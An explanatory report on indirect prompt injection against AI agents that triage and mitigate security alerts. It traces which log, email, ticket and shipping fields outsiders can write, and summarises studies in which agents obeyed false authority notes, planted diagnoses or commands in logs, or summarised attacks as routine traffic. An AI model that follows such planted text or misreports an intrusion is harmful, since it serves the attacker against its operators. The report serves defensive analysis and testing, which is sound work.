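# Prompt injection and tool misuse in AI agents that can act on security alerts

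## How AI agents came to act on security alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. It works from telemetry, which is the logs, measurements, request traces and alerts that systems record about themselves. Until recently, people read the telemetry and decided how to respond, with help from scripts. Since about 2024, suppliers have sold AI agents to do the same work. An agent is a language model that reads data and calls tools in a loop until it marks its task complete. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data or change something.

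Some of these agents only write up what they find. Others can take mitigation actions, such as cutting a computer off from the network, blocking an internet address or disabling an employee's account, to stop or limit a suspected attack or disruption. Much of what an agent reads comes from outside the organisation, and some of it comes from attackers, so anyone who gives an agent this authority has to consider who else can influence how the agent uses it.

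### One alert, from detection to mitigation

A hypothetical distributor has 2,000 computers and three warehouses. At 2:10 one morning, security software on a warehouse office computer records that a spreadsheet has started a command-line program, and that the program has contacted an internet address no other company machine has ever used. A detection rule matches the pattern and raises an alert.

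The next step is triage, in which the analyst on duty quickly judges whether the alert is worth pursuing and how urgently. The analyst checks whether the IT department runs anything like this at night and whether the address appears on lists of known malicious addresses. The main pressure at this stage is the length of the queue. In the 2026 workshop paper *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington describes analysts who face thousands of alerts a day and the "alert fatigue" that results.

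This alert survives triage, so the analyst investigates. The mail records show that the spreadsheet arrived the previous afternoon, attached to a message disguised as a carrier's invoice. Two other employees received the spreadsheet, and one opened it. That employee's account has since logged in from a country where the company has no staff. The analyst concludes that someone has stolen a password and has a foothold on two computers.

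Mitigation comes last. The analyst isolates both computers so they can reach only the security team's server, blocks the address at the firewall, and disables the account until its owner has a new password. Each step has a drawback even when it is the right one. For example, a warehouse that prints its shipping labels from one of those computers can't print any until someone reconnects it.

### Scripts, playbooks and agents

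SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. Addington sorts the automation into three generations, beginning with the scripts of the 2000s. A script might block any address with fifty failed logins in a minute. It needs constant upkeep and ignores context, so it will block the company's own payroll provider as readily as it blocks an attacker.

From about 2015, SOCs moved to playbooks, which are predefined flow charts that software follows across many connected products. This software is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A playbook for suspicious email might extract the link from a message, look it up in a reputation service, and delete every copy of the message if the score is bad enough. Such a playbook fails when an attack doesn't follow the expected steps, for example when the link is in a picture of a QR code and there is no text to extract.

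An agent's model receives the alert and a set of tools, and chooses each query based on what the last one returned, so nobody has to set the steps in advance. In the distributor's case, an agent could follow the trail from a strange program to an email to a foreign login even if nobody had foreseen that route. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that Google's agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, and that it does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes.

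The same flexibility gives agents weaknesses that playbooks lack. Addington lists random failure, invented facts and susceptibility to prompt injection. A playbook does the same thing each time it receives the same input. An attacker can still trigger the wrong action with false data, perhaps by forging the address that the playbook blocks, but text in a log cannot add a step to the playbook the way it can with an agent.

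In practice the generations overlap. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* puts agents and rule-based workflows in one workspace. On Palo Alto Networks' agent platform, a single agent action can be an entire playbook or script. Google's containment feature, still in preview in June 2026, pairs agents that gather evidence with fixed playbooks. Buyers are therefore often choosing where in a workflow to rely on a model's judgement, and the rest can stay as predictable as before.

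### The agent's loop

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides the work of agents that repair faults in IT systems into activation, analysis and the submission of a solution. Agents in a security operations center (SOC) work in the same way, though for security work it helps to split the final stage into diagnosis and action.

An agent usually starts in response to an alert from a fixed rule or an anomaly detector, but a support ticket or a message in a chat channel can also trigger it. Whatever the trigger contains becomes the agent's first input.

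The agent then gathers telemetry. The model writes a short text request that names a tool and gives the details, such as "mail records for this user since noon". A surrounding program runs the request, so the model never accesses the network itself, and adds the result to the model's earlier input. The model processes all of this text again and writes the next request, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. The tools range from narrow functions that fetch one kind of record to direct command-line access, which lets an agent do almost anything the machine allows.

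Once the model has enough information, it writes a diagnosis and gives its reasons. In a 2025 Google outline, the agent reviews the details of the event, runs queries, adds intelligence about known threats and reaches a verdict. It then recommends next steps to an analyst and takes no further action. In other designs, the same agent acts on the diagnosis or a second agent carries out the repair. Letting an agent act is a small technical step, because a request to disable an account has the same form as a request to read a log but requires a different permission.

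### Three modes of authority

Once an agent has reached a diagnosis, it can recommend a mitigation for a person to carry out, prepare one and execute it after a person approves, or act alone.

The industry's terms are looser than this. Pasquini and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for an engineer who makes the repair personally, while vendors mostly use it for an approval button. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos distinguishes human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop, where the system acts while someone who can interrupt it watches. For decisions about authority, an agent supervised this way counts as acting alone, because it may isolate a computer before the supervisor knows.

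The mode depends more on the action than on the product. One agent might close false alarms by itself, ask before isolating a computer, and only suggest changes to the firewall. Suppliers defend the third mode, full autonomy, mainly for its speed. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *How AI agents are driving the future of security operations*, by the Gartner analyst Craig Lawson, still described full autonomy as not viable. A year later, customers can select it as a setting.

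### What current products may do unattended

Microsoft sells several systems at different points on this scale. Its May 2026 documentation describes a Security Alert Triage Agent that starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. If the agent judges the alert a false alarm, it marks it as one and closes it without asking anyone, but if it judges the threat real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The permissions Microsoft lists allow it to read security data, manage alerts and, for alerts about email, read the messages. None of them would let it isolate a computer. Closing alerts is still risky, because an attacker who can get a real intrusion labelled a false alarm may not need the agent to do anything else.

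A broader system, Perception, followed in November 2026. Its "red" agents simulate attacks, its "blue" agents detect and investigate them, and its "green" agents fix weaknesses. Microsoft promises that Perception will require approval before critical actions and follow least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It also advises customers to start with low-risk uses. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer set, but security teams must approve high-impact actions. Those teams also decide which actions need approval, so in effect the customer defines "high-impact".

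Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduces vulnerability shielding, an AI-based function in preview that protects systems with known flaws until someone installs the permanent fix. During an active attack, it applies controls autonomously. It is on by default, so an organisation can have autonomous mitigation without having chosen it.

CrowdStrike more openly lets the customer choose the mode. Each workflow in its Charlotte product has an autonomy level, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. CrowdStrike (2026) also describes an approval step for individual tools, in which an agent pauses when it calls a tool classed as sensitive. An analyst can then inspect the record of the agent's work and approve or reject the call. Analysts can also stop an agent partway through a task.

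The rule in *Agentic Assistant security*, part of Palo Alto Networks' documentation for its Cortex AgentiX platform, sounds stricter. It says that sensitive actions always need a user's explicit approval and that the assistant cannot exceed the permissions of the person using it. Customers can mark actions that change production systems as sensitive, but the documented approval guarantee does not cover such actions if they are left unmarked.

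Companies that run security for other organizations have also automated part of this work. Sophos provides detection and response services to more than 60,000 customers, and autonomous functions review and close over half of the cases. Bugal told PCQuest that some precautions can begin before an investigation ends, such as stopping a suspicious process from spreading to other systems or preventing a user from opening new sessions. He argues that these steps are acceptable because they can be reversed, and he wants a person to be able to interrupt anything that could affect essential systems.

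All of this comes from the suppliers' own descriptions of their controls, which establish what a customer can configure. Determining whether a given customer has configured the controls well requires checking that customer's settings.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model serve the aims of the text's author instead of those of the model's operator. The attacker can type the text into the model's input (direct injection) or place it in data that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a log entry (indirect injection). Indirect injection matters most for an agent in a SOC, because its job is to read other people's data. Addington describes a web request in which the field that normally names the visitor's browser contains an instruction to add the attacker's address to the list of trusted addresses. The web server logs the request as usual,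 and an agent later reads the log.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language. The program around the model builds that sequence by joining the operator's instructions, the alert, and every record that the tools return. Markers can label the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight, but this weighting is only a learned tendency. The model processes a sentence in an email through the same calculation as a sentence in the operator's instructions, and no separate mechanism stops the email from having the effect of an instruction.

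Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the customer's data through separate channels, so that the database never executes the data. Standard language models have no equivalent separation. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure "instruction boundary collapse" and attributes it to the fact that models have no built-in, verifiable way to tell which text carries privilege. Models do recognise many planted instructions, but the rate varies widely with the model and the attacker's effort. The survey concludes that the weakness may be structural, and that designers should build systems that stay safe even if models still sometimes confuse data with instructions.

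The attacker's text doesn't have to look like an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues built an attack that plants false explanations. In their example, the attacker uses a log entry to suggest that an error comes from an incompatible version of the database software and that downgrading to an older version, which has a known security hole, would fix it. An agent that accepts the explanation is still doing its assigned task when it chooses the attacker's fix. A filter that looks for commands in the telemetry has little to detect.

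### Tool misuse and the confused deputy

Tool misuse is the harmful use of a tool that the agent has permission to call, whether an attacker or the agent's own error causes it. Addington calls the two cases the hijacked agent and the clumsy agent. The clumsy agent detects heavy processor use on a domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network, mistakes it for illicit cryptocurrency mining, and shuts the server down, so nobody can log in. A hijacked agent could send the same command. Defences against prompt injection would help only with the hijacked agent, but limiting which servers the tool can shut down would help with both.

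A hijacked agent is what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

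Xu and colleagues apply the idea to agents, which use their privileges on someone else's behalf and take instructions in ordinary language. An outsider cannot disable a warehouse manager's account, but the agent can. If the outsider's text leads the agent to call the tool that does this, the identity system receives a valid request from an authorised account and carries it out. Access control usually checks who is making a request, not who prompted it. Careful permissions therefore reduce the problem without removing it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) makes this point, noting that an agent with appropriate access can still encounter a malicious instruction in an outside document.

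### The distributor's agent

Suppose the distributor gives the night shift's work to an agent. The company and its figures are illustrative, but the arrangement combines things that real products and logistics systems can already do.

The agent reads five kinds of data. Two of them are logs of web requests to the site where customers place and track orders, and endpoint alerts from the security software on the 2,000 computers. The agent also reads company email, carriers' messages confirming or changing pickups, and the reported positions of vehicles travelling between the three warehouses and the customers.

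The agent can block internet addresses, isolate computers, disable accounts and change firewall rules, which are ordinary powers in a SOC. It can also hold or reroute shipments. The distributor added the shipping tools because thieves steal freight by posing as carriers, and thieves who send a forged pickup message at midnight can empty a loading bay by morning. But a wrong hold leaves a customer without goods, and a wrong reroute could deliver the freight to the thieves. For each tool, the company still has to choose whether the agent recommends an action, acts after approval or acts alone.

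## Tracing what outsiders can write into the agent's evidence

The distributor needs to know who can write the text its agent reads before deciding what the agent may do alone. Parts of a single record can come from different sources. When a stranger opens the order-tracking page, the log entry combines the time and status code from the web server with the page address and browser description sent by the stranger's browser.

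An organisation can trace what outsiders can write into the agent's evidence by listing every source the agent reads, marking who can write to each field, and checking which fields are kept in storage and reach the model. The list records provenance, meaning which system produced each piece of data and who could have written it. It also shows where an attacker could inject text for the agent to read.

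### Listing sources and marking fields

The list should start from the agent's tools, because the agent can read whatever they return. The log store and the mailbox are obvious entries, but lookups on outside websites, notes saved from earlier cases, and the tools' own descriptions are easier to miss. If the agent has a command-line tool, the organisation has to assume that it can read any file its account can open.

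LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* traces data from "sources" to "sinks", the software-security terms for where data enters a system and where it ends up. Its author, a security consultant, draws these flows on paper. Log files are easy to misjudge without a drawing, because the company's own server writes them but outsiders supply much of their content.

Most fields fit one of four marks. A field is closed if only the organisation's own systems set it, such as a time from the server's clock. It is constrained if an outsider can influence the value but can't write prose in it; Pasquini and colleagues give the visitor's internet address as an example. It is open if any outsider can fill it with text of their choosing. The fourth mark is for fields that become open after a break-in, when an intruder controls a computer or an employee's account. A SOC agent reads many of these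 because its job is to examine computers that someone may have broken into.

### Fields in network and computer records

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) consider an attacker who has no password and no access to the internal network. This attacker can still write to the browser identifier, web address, request contents, domain query and attempted username.

The visitor's own software fills in the browser identifier, the field in Addington's example. The server doesn't verify it, and the web standard that LevelBlue cites sets no maximum length for it. A visitor can also put text in the logged web address by requesting a page that doesn't exist, because the server will usually log the invented address. A domain query looks up the internet address behind a name. Anyone who owns a domain can add their own words in front of it, and those words enter the company's lookup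 logs when an employee's computer follows a link to that name.

When LevelBlue attempted a Windows login with 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain, Windows kept all 240 in its record of the failed login. Documentation that LevelBlue had found limited the username to 20 characters. Microsoft decided that the behavior didn't need an immediate fix. The same record includes the name of the connecting computer, which that computer supplies itself.

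Cloud services give outsiders more places to write. *The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, reports that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to customers, read the raw entries as well as their metadata. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service, including storage, load balancing and web functions, where a stranger could leave text in the browser identifier. An attacker who didn't know which services a company used could send the same text to all of them. Google's fix stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links in its log summaries, but strangers can still write to the logs.

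An intruder who already controls a computer can write to many more fields. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) connected an agent to Velociraptor, a tool for examining computers after a break-in, and hid text in the command of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. Intruders often use such tasks to keep their access, so an agent looking for intruders has good reason to read them. File names, account names and the computer's name also need to be marked as writable by outsiders.

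Nakajima also placed text in the headers that a web server returns with a page. The agent encountered it during enrichment, when it looks up more information about a suspicious address. If the attacker runs the server at that address, the agent collects the attacker's text as it investigates.

Each field has to be marked separately because one may be enough to change the agent's verdict. In *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. Altering a single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict, and the agent's reasoning remained coherent.

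### Why blocked attacks and errors leave text behind

A firewall still records the requests it blocks. Analysts want that record because it shows what the attacker tried. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a Cloudflare configuration in which the firewall logs a blocked request word for word. The security company Tenet used such records in its Ghostjacking demonstrations to mislead agents that could change a company's systems.

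An ordinary request might only add one to a counter, while a blocked request gets a detailed log entry and perhaps an alert. An attacker may therefore want the firewall to block the request. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to influence the agent that investigates it.

Error messages carry outside text for a similar reason. A programmer can't easily fix a failure without knowing what input caused it, so applications copy the input into the message. When Pasquini and colleagues asked to follow a nonexistent user in a test social network, the application logged the invented username. When they requested a missing page, the log entry included the invented path twice, along with the referrer, a field that normally names the page a visitor came from.

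Some error reports come from outside the organisation. Websites use services such as Sentry and Datadog to collect errors from visitors' browsers, which need a key to submit reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that Sentry's key is public and can only be used to submit reports. Anyone who copies it from a page's code can report an error that never happened. Tenet found at least 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys. It also found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

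In the Sentry attack, the sender chose the names of some fields as well as their values. An inventory that covers only values would omit those names, so any source that accepts new field names needs a row for them too.

### Email, tickets and text that others pass on

Any sender can write an email's subject, body, display name and attachment names. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tested real email agents with messages that misled the agent about the status of its email task instead of openly replacing the task. Of the 67 suppliers informed of the risk, 22 formally acknowledged it.

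Customers and suppliers can often open support tickets, even though tickets look more like internal data. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni on agents in ServiceNow, a widely used ticketing platform. Costello added a line to a ticket, and the agent that read it enlisted two others, one that could read customer records and one that could send email. The request reached those two from another agent, with no sign that it had started with someone writing in a ticket. ServiceNow responded that the system was working as designed, and warned customers about the risk.

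Output from other agents needs its own mark. In one of Tenet's demonstrations, Sentry's agent read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent then trusted that finding. A cautious rule is to give an agent's summary the same mark as the field most open to outsiders among those the agent read for it.

The rule also applies to memory. Some agents save notes on past incidents for later use. If a note quotes an attacker's email, that text can reappear weeks later in a record that the company's own agent wrote. Tenable demonstrated something similar with Gemini's search personalisation. A malicious web page inserted queries into a visitor's search history, and the model later read them as background about that person.

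Connected third-party tools can introduce outsiders' text through their results and through their descriptions, which explain in ordinary language what each tool does. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Samyoun and colleagues, 2026) studied tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software. A malicious description could lead an agent to finish its real work and then make one more call, which sent the user's request and the agent's answer to the attacker. Descriptions don't pass through the log store, so someone has to read them when the organisation connects a tool and again whenever the supplier changes it.

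### Tracing with a harmless marker

A field list based on documentation will contain mistakes, as the 240 characters in the Windows login record show. The organisation can test its list by sending in a unique, meaningless string as a marker and searching for where it appears.

Pasquini and colleagues automated this for web applications. Their program browses the application and lists every address that accepts input. It then sends requests with the marker in each header, cookie and form field, adds fields named after the marker, and requests pages that don't exist. Afterwards it searches all the logs, measurements and request traces for the marker, including versions with different capitalization or encoded in base64. The search can find only entry points that the requests covered, so staff who know the application should add any that the program missed.

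In the main experiment, every 100 requests left an average of about 75 marked records on the social network, 22 on a hotel booking site and 5.5 on an online shop. One request can leave several records, so these figures are not the share of requests that got through. One run on the social network left only 29 marked records from 120 requests, or about 24 per 100, so a single run is a poor guide to an application's usual rate.

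An application with a low rate can still have many ways in. When the researchers grouped the marked records by format, the shop had 132 formats, compared with 84 for the social network and 12 for the hotel site. The shop also produced more telemetry that outsiders couldn't write to, which made an agent less likely to come across the marked records.

Storage can also change the text. On the hotel site, outsiders could write only to request traces that recorded web addresses. Web addresses replace spaces and some punctuation with codes, which often garbled the researchers' text so badly that the agent ignored it. A good marker therefore includes both a unique string and a short harmless sentence, and a longer version shows where a system cuts text off. Each field should also have its own numbered marker, because Pasquini and colleagues often found it hard to tell which request had produced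 which record.

The last step is to check whether the stored text reaches the model, by searching the input that the surrounding program sends it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured this step separately, using a tool that selects relevant log excerpts for a model to summarise. The tool never retrieved a single plain record planted among 100 logs. When the planted record resembled a security event, the tool retrieved it every time from 100 logs but never from 50. If text from a field doesn't reach the model in one test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it can't.

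Whether an agent reads injected text also depends on the route its investigation takes. In a worked example on the social network, Pasquini and colleagues' agent used its first four steps for measurements and encountered the injected text only in the fifth, when it opened the web server's logs. A different alert might have sent it elsewhere, so the test should cover several kinds of alert.

*Poisoning the SOC*, presented by John Seymour of Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, is the study closest to a general inventory. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, the system that collects an organisation's security logs and makes them searchable. He then tested whether text in each field reached and influenced the agents built on top of it. The abstract doesn't name the fields, and even a full list would only be a starting point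 for the distributor, whose own systems may cut, drop or rewrite different ones.

### Causing the alert that starts the agent

Injected text has no effect until an agent reads it, but an attacker can often make that happen by triggering an alert. In Pasquini and colleagues' main tests, an alert started the agent when an application returned more than 100 web errors within 60 seconds. The requests that planted the text also produced errors, so one burst of traffic could both plant the text and start the agent. Repeated failed logins or password resets could trigger other common alert rules.

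An attacker who chooses which alert to trigger also influences where the agent looks first. After a burst of missing-page errors, the agent is likely to open the web server's logs, and a false explanation for missing pages will fit the errors it finds there.

An agent that starts from tickets can give an outsider even more control, since whoever opens the ticket chooses when the agent runs and what the ticket says. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker can plant the text and wait for the next run. The inventory should therefore mark which alert rules outsiders can trigger, just as it marks which fields they can write. For example, any visitor can trigger a rule about web errors, but normally only someone who already has inside access can trigger one about new administrator accounts.

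### Shipping documents and false positions

An agent that handles shipments reads even more material from other companies. Carriers write pickup notes, customers write booking requests, and suppliers describe the goods in shipping documents. Many of the fields in these records accept free text because deliveries have exceptions, such as a broken gate or a customer who is closed on Friday.

This makes injected text harder to recognise than it is in a network log. An instruction looks out of place in a browser identifier but is normal in a carrier's message, whose whole purpose may be to say "hold until Thursday". Because the agent can't ignore all instructions from carriers, it has to establish whether the sender is allowed to give that instruction about that shipment.

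There appears to be no published test of injected text against an agent that can hold or reroute freight. The nearest work covers documents and purchasing. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted text in invented shipping manifests, supplier quotes and chemical safety sheets, then had models turn them into standard records. In all six document tasks they tried, false facts were more effective than openly telling the model to ignore its instructions. But the models only produced documents and had no control over goods.

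*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a restocking agent that reads an invoice the attacker controls. None of the three models tested placed the inflated order in 15 attempts each. But the attack counted as successful only if the agent ordered more than 10,000 of some item, so a false order for 9,000 would have counted as a failed attack.

The network cases still partly apply to freight. In both, an outsider fills in a field, such as a username or a pickup note, which a system stores and an agent reads. Fewer strangers can write to a carrier's booking system than to a public website, because carriers usually have to log in. But a thief with a stolen carrier account can log in too, and a forged pickup change might both trigger the agent and give it false evidence.

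Position data can mislead an agent without containing any text. Ships regularly broadcast their identity, position, speed, course and voyage details, taking the position from satellite navigation. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. The ship then broadcasts that position without anyone on board having changed anything. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measured the problem worldwide using broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels. The researchers looked for physically implausible movements and checked whether other vessels showed the same anomaly.

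Many vehicle trackers use the same satellite signals, and their reports usually pass through another company's system before reaching the customer. A thief could interfere with the signal, the tracker or the report. If the agent then holds a shipment because the lorry appears to be far from its route, it has followed its operator's instructions correctly but acted on false data. A constrained field, such as coordinates, can therefore be as dangerous as free text when an action depends on it. Coordinates can't contain a text marker, but the organisation can report a test vehicle at a recognisable false location and check whether the agent receives it.

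### The distributor's field table

The distributor now runs its own trace. The fields and results below are illustrative.

| Source and field | Who can write it | Mark | Result of the marker test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web log: time | The distributor's server | Closed | Reaches the model |
| Web log: visitor's internet address | Any visitor, within limits | Constrained | Reaches the model |
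| Web log: browser identifier | Any visitor | Open | First 256 characters reach the model |
| Web log: requested address | Any visitor | Open | Reaches the model with spaces encoded |
| Endpoint alert: attempted username | Anyone who can reach a login service | Open | Reaches the model in full |
| Endpoint alert: name of a downloaded file | Email senders and websites | Open | Reaches the model in full |
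| Endpoint alert: scheduled-task command | An intruder on that computer | Open after a break-in | Reaches the model in full |
| Email: subject and body | Any sender | Open | Reaches the model in full |
| Email: text inside attachments | Any sender | Open | Doesn't reach the model |
| Carrier message: pickup note | Carrier staff, or a thief using their account | Open after a break-in at the carrier | Reaches the model in full |
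| Carrier message: pickup time | Carrier staff, or a thief using their account | Constrained | Reaches the model |
| Vehicle report: position | The carrier's tracker, or someone interfering with it | Constrained | Test location reaches the model |
| Vehicle report: driver's comment | Drivers and carrier staff | Open after a break-in at the carrier | Reaches the model in full |
| Agent's notes on past cases | The agent, quoting any field above | Open | Reaches the model in full |

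Nobody had listed the driver's comment before the test. The distributor had thought vehicle reports contained only coordinates, but the carrier's system attaches a comment box to each report, and the marker came through that box.

The table also shows which tools each outsider can influence. A stranger with no account can write several of the fields the agent considers before it blocks an address or disables an employee's account. Holding or rerouting a shipment depends mainly on carrier messages and vehicle reports, which are harder for a stranger to reach. But if the agent also accepts pickup changes by ordinary email, a thief needs only a convincing message.

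The entry for attachments depends on the current set-up, in which the agent receives an attachment's name and scan result but not its contents. If someone later added a tool that opens attachments, every sender could also write text the agent reads in the contents, and the distributor would have to repeat that part of the trace.

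## How often injected text changes what the agent does

A stranger can put a sentence in the distributor's web log, and the agent may well read it. How the agent responds depends on the wording of the sentence, the agent's task, and the model it runs on. Published tests have found attack success rates from zero to 100%, sometimes for the same model. A single score for resistance to prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle security alerts.

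### Four kinds of injected text

A crude command tells the model to ignore its instructions and report that nothing is wrong. It isn't written to blend in with the log entry around it.

A false claim of authority looks like a note from someone the model might defer to. For example, a log field might contain a note, supposedly from a SOC administrator, that the company has already approved the logged activity.

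Injected text can imitate structure by copying the markers that separate parts of the model's input. The text appears to end the log entry, then adds what looks like the verdict of a finished analysis.

A plausible false diagnosis, such as the incompatible database version in the earlier example, gives the agent an explanation for the problem it is investigating and a fix that suits the attacker.

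Attackers can combine these techniques. In text hidden in a scheduled task, Nakajima first closed the surrounding data structure, then claimed to be a security administrator.

Crude commands now mostly fail, partly because developers train models to resist the well-known phrases. They are also easy to spot, since there is no legitimate reason for a browser identifier to contain orders for an AI system. The other three kinds of injected text resemble material the agent legitimately relies on. SOC staff do mark activity as approved, and an agent that ignored every such note would keep raising alarms about the company's own security tests. Real input also contains end markers and earlier verdicts, and the model receives the attacker's copies as the same kind of text. A false diagnosis is even harder to reject, because the operator asked the agent for a diagnosis.

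### Classifying, summarising and advising

Pandey and Bhujang tested the first three kinds on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They also tried crude commands disguised as encoded data. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each test, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and added the injected text to one field in each attack entry that an outsider could write to. They counted an attempt as successful if the model called the attack harmless, omitted it or played it down in the summary, or recommended doing nothing.

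The researchers repeated every test at four levels of defence, the first of which had none. At the second level, they labelled each field and told the model the contents were untrusted data. At the third, they added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. At the fourth, they kept the labels, dropped the filter, and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as one of three prewritten recommendations. With four kinds of text and three tasks, this made 48 conditions.

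| Task and injected text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify: crude command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classify: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify: imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise: crude command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summarise: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
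| Summarise: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advise: crude command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advise: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advise: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The table omits the disguised commands because they never worked. The main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

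Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. A model writing a summary chooses what to mention and how strongly to word it, so injected text has more ways to affect the result. In one case, the model summarised an unmistakable database attack in a log entry as routine traffic. Without defences, injected text that imitated structure corrupted 96% of summaries. None of the corrupted summaries carried an explicit "benign" label, so a monitoring program that searched for that label would have missed them all.

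Across all 48 conditions, average success was 26.6%, 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% at the four levels of defence, from weakest to strongest. But half the conditions used crude or disguised commands, which an informed attacker wouldn't send. For false authority and imitated structure alone, average success fell from about 50% with no defence to about 23% at each of the two strongest levels. An attacker who knew which kind of injection suited each task would succeed more often.

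Counterintuitively, fixing the output format raised the success rate of false claims of authority in the classification task from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang argue that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim, and that the claim leads it to choose "benign" more often because it can no longer express a mixed judgement. They didn't test this explanation separately.

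### Plausible false diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues tested the fourth kind on agents with more freedom, which could read telemetry, run commands and submit a fix. They combined their three applications with two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025), and three aims for the attacker. The aims were to make the agent install software from the attacker's source, downgrade a program to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials.

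In about 90% of the trials, the agent's fix matched the attacker's. Another model judged the matches, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 decisions they checked by hand. A trial counted as a successful attack once the agent submitted the fix, so the 90% measures bad decisions, not completed break-ins.

The attack succeeded in 96% of trials on GPT-4o and 84% on the newer GPT-4.1, which more often noticed that the altered log entries looked broken and had no reason to contain repair advice. Attacks on GPT-4.1 still succeeded 82% of the time when the agent was designed to review its own steps. Attacks that aimed to cause a downgrade succeeded most often, at 93%, probably because downgrades look most like ordinary repairs.

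For comparison, the researchers took ten standard prompt injections from public sources and attached the same malicious fix to each. They ran each three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards switched off. None succeeded. In 54% of the runs the agent identified the entries as malicious and proposed countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored them. Only the wording of the injected text had changed, so this is good evidence that the original attack worked because of its plausible diagnosis.

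The agents also made the attacker's explanation more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in its diagnosis. Anyone checking the diagnosis would have found a correct detail that an outsider couldn't easily know.

### Agents that run the planted command

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured whether agents would run a command they found in a log. Shah placed 32 attack texts in realistic records on Amazon's cloud service, such as application logs and error reports. Each of the eight models had tools for reading the records and running commands. Shah tested each model five times on each text, for 160 trials per model. The test program intercepted every command before it could do harm.

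The agent's standard instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems. A second version told it to report its findings and not to execute any fixes. The last column of the table shows the results for that version.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Ran the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
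| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Disguise mattered in this experiment too. In five trials each, GPT-4o never followed a text with an obvious override marker but always followed one that cited an invented procedure number. When Devstral ran a planted command, its output gave the reason that the logs documented the command as the solution. Commercial filters rarely detected the texts when they were inside log entries.

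The instruction not to execute fixes cut the rate to below 2% in seven of the eight models. It's a simple precaution, but it limits the agent to reporting. Shah counted commands, so the experiment doesn't show how many reports recommended the attacker's fix. Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that some would.

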